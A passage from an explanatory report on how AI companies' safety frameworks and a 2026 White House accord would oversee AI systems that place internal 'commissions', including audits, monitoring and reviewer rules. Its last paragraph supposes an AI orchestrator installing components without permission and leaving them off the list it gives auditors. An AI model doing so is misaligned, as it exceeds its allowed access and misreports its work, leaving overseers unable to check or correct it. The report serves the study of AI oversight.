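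Acting on an expectation is sensible for a rule meant to take effect before the danger does, but it also makes the consequences less definite. Anthropic's policy requires an outside reviewer when a Risk Report covers models that cross the threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer gets a nearly complete copy and may publish criticisms. But if the threshold is met because of expected future models, it isn't obvious that a report on the present ones needs this review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request a review in any case and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

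The other two leading American companies had comparable thresholds before their models did this much of the work. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that helped every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would require strong security. If a model could fully automate AI research, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This second rule is one of the few that could stop all commissions inside a company, but it doesn't affect the thousands of smaller commissions that might come before that point. As of September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for a review of the safety case before models that reached its thresholds for AI research were released or used internally on a large scale. The review covers the model that will order components, but not the individual orders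 it places.

The newest promises come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The signatories also agreed to protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

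The accord is voluntary and at first had no deadlines. In December the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they are also to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

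Whether these commitments affect a commission depends on the standards each company adopts in January, because the commitments are not tied to a model's release or to any particular step inside a company. A standard might require a person to approve every change to an evaluator, or only require the company to have a policy on such changes. An auditor could check compliance with the first kind of standard against records of actual changes, and with the second by reading the policy.

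Auditors could learn a good deal by choosing, say, 20 components at random from those that a company's AI systems had recently put into use, and asking for each one's order, test results, approver and the saved copy of the component it replaced. They would need to draw the sample from what was running on the company's computers, because a list supplied by the orchestrator might leave out any component that it had installed without permission.
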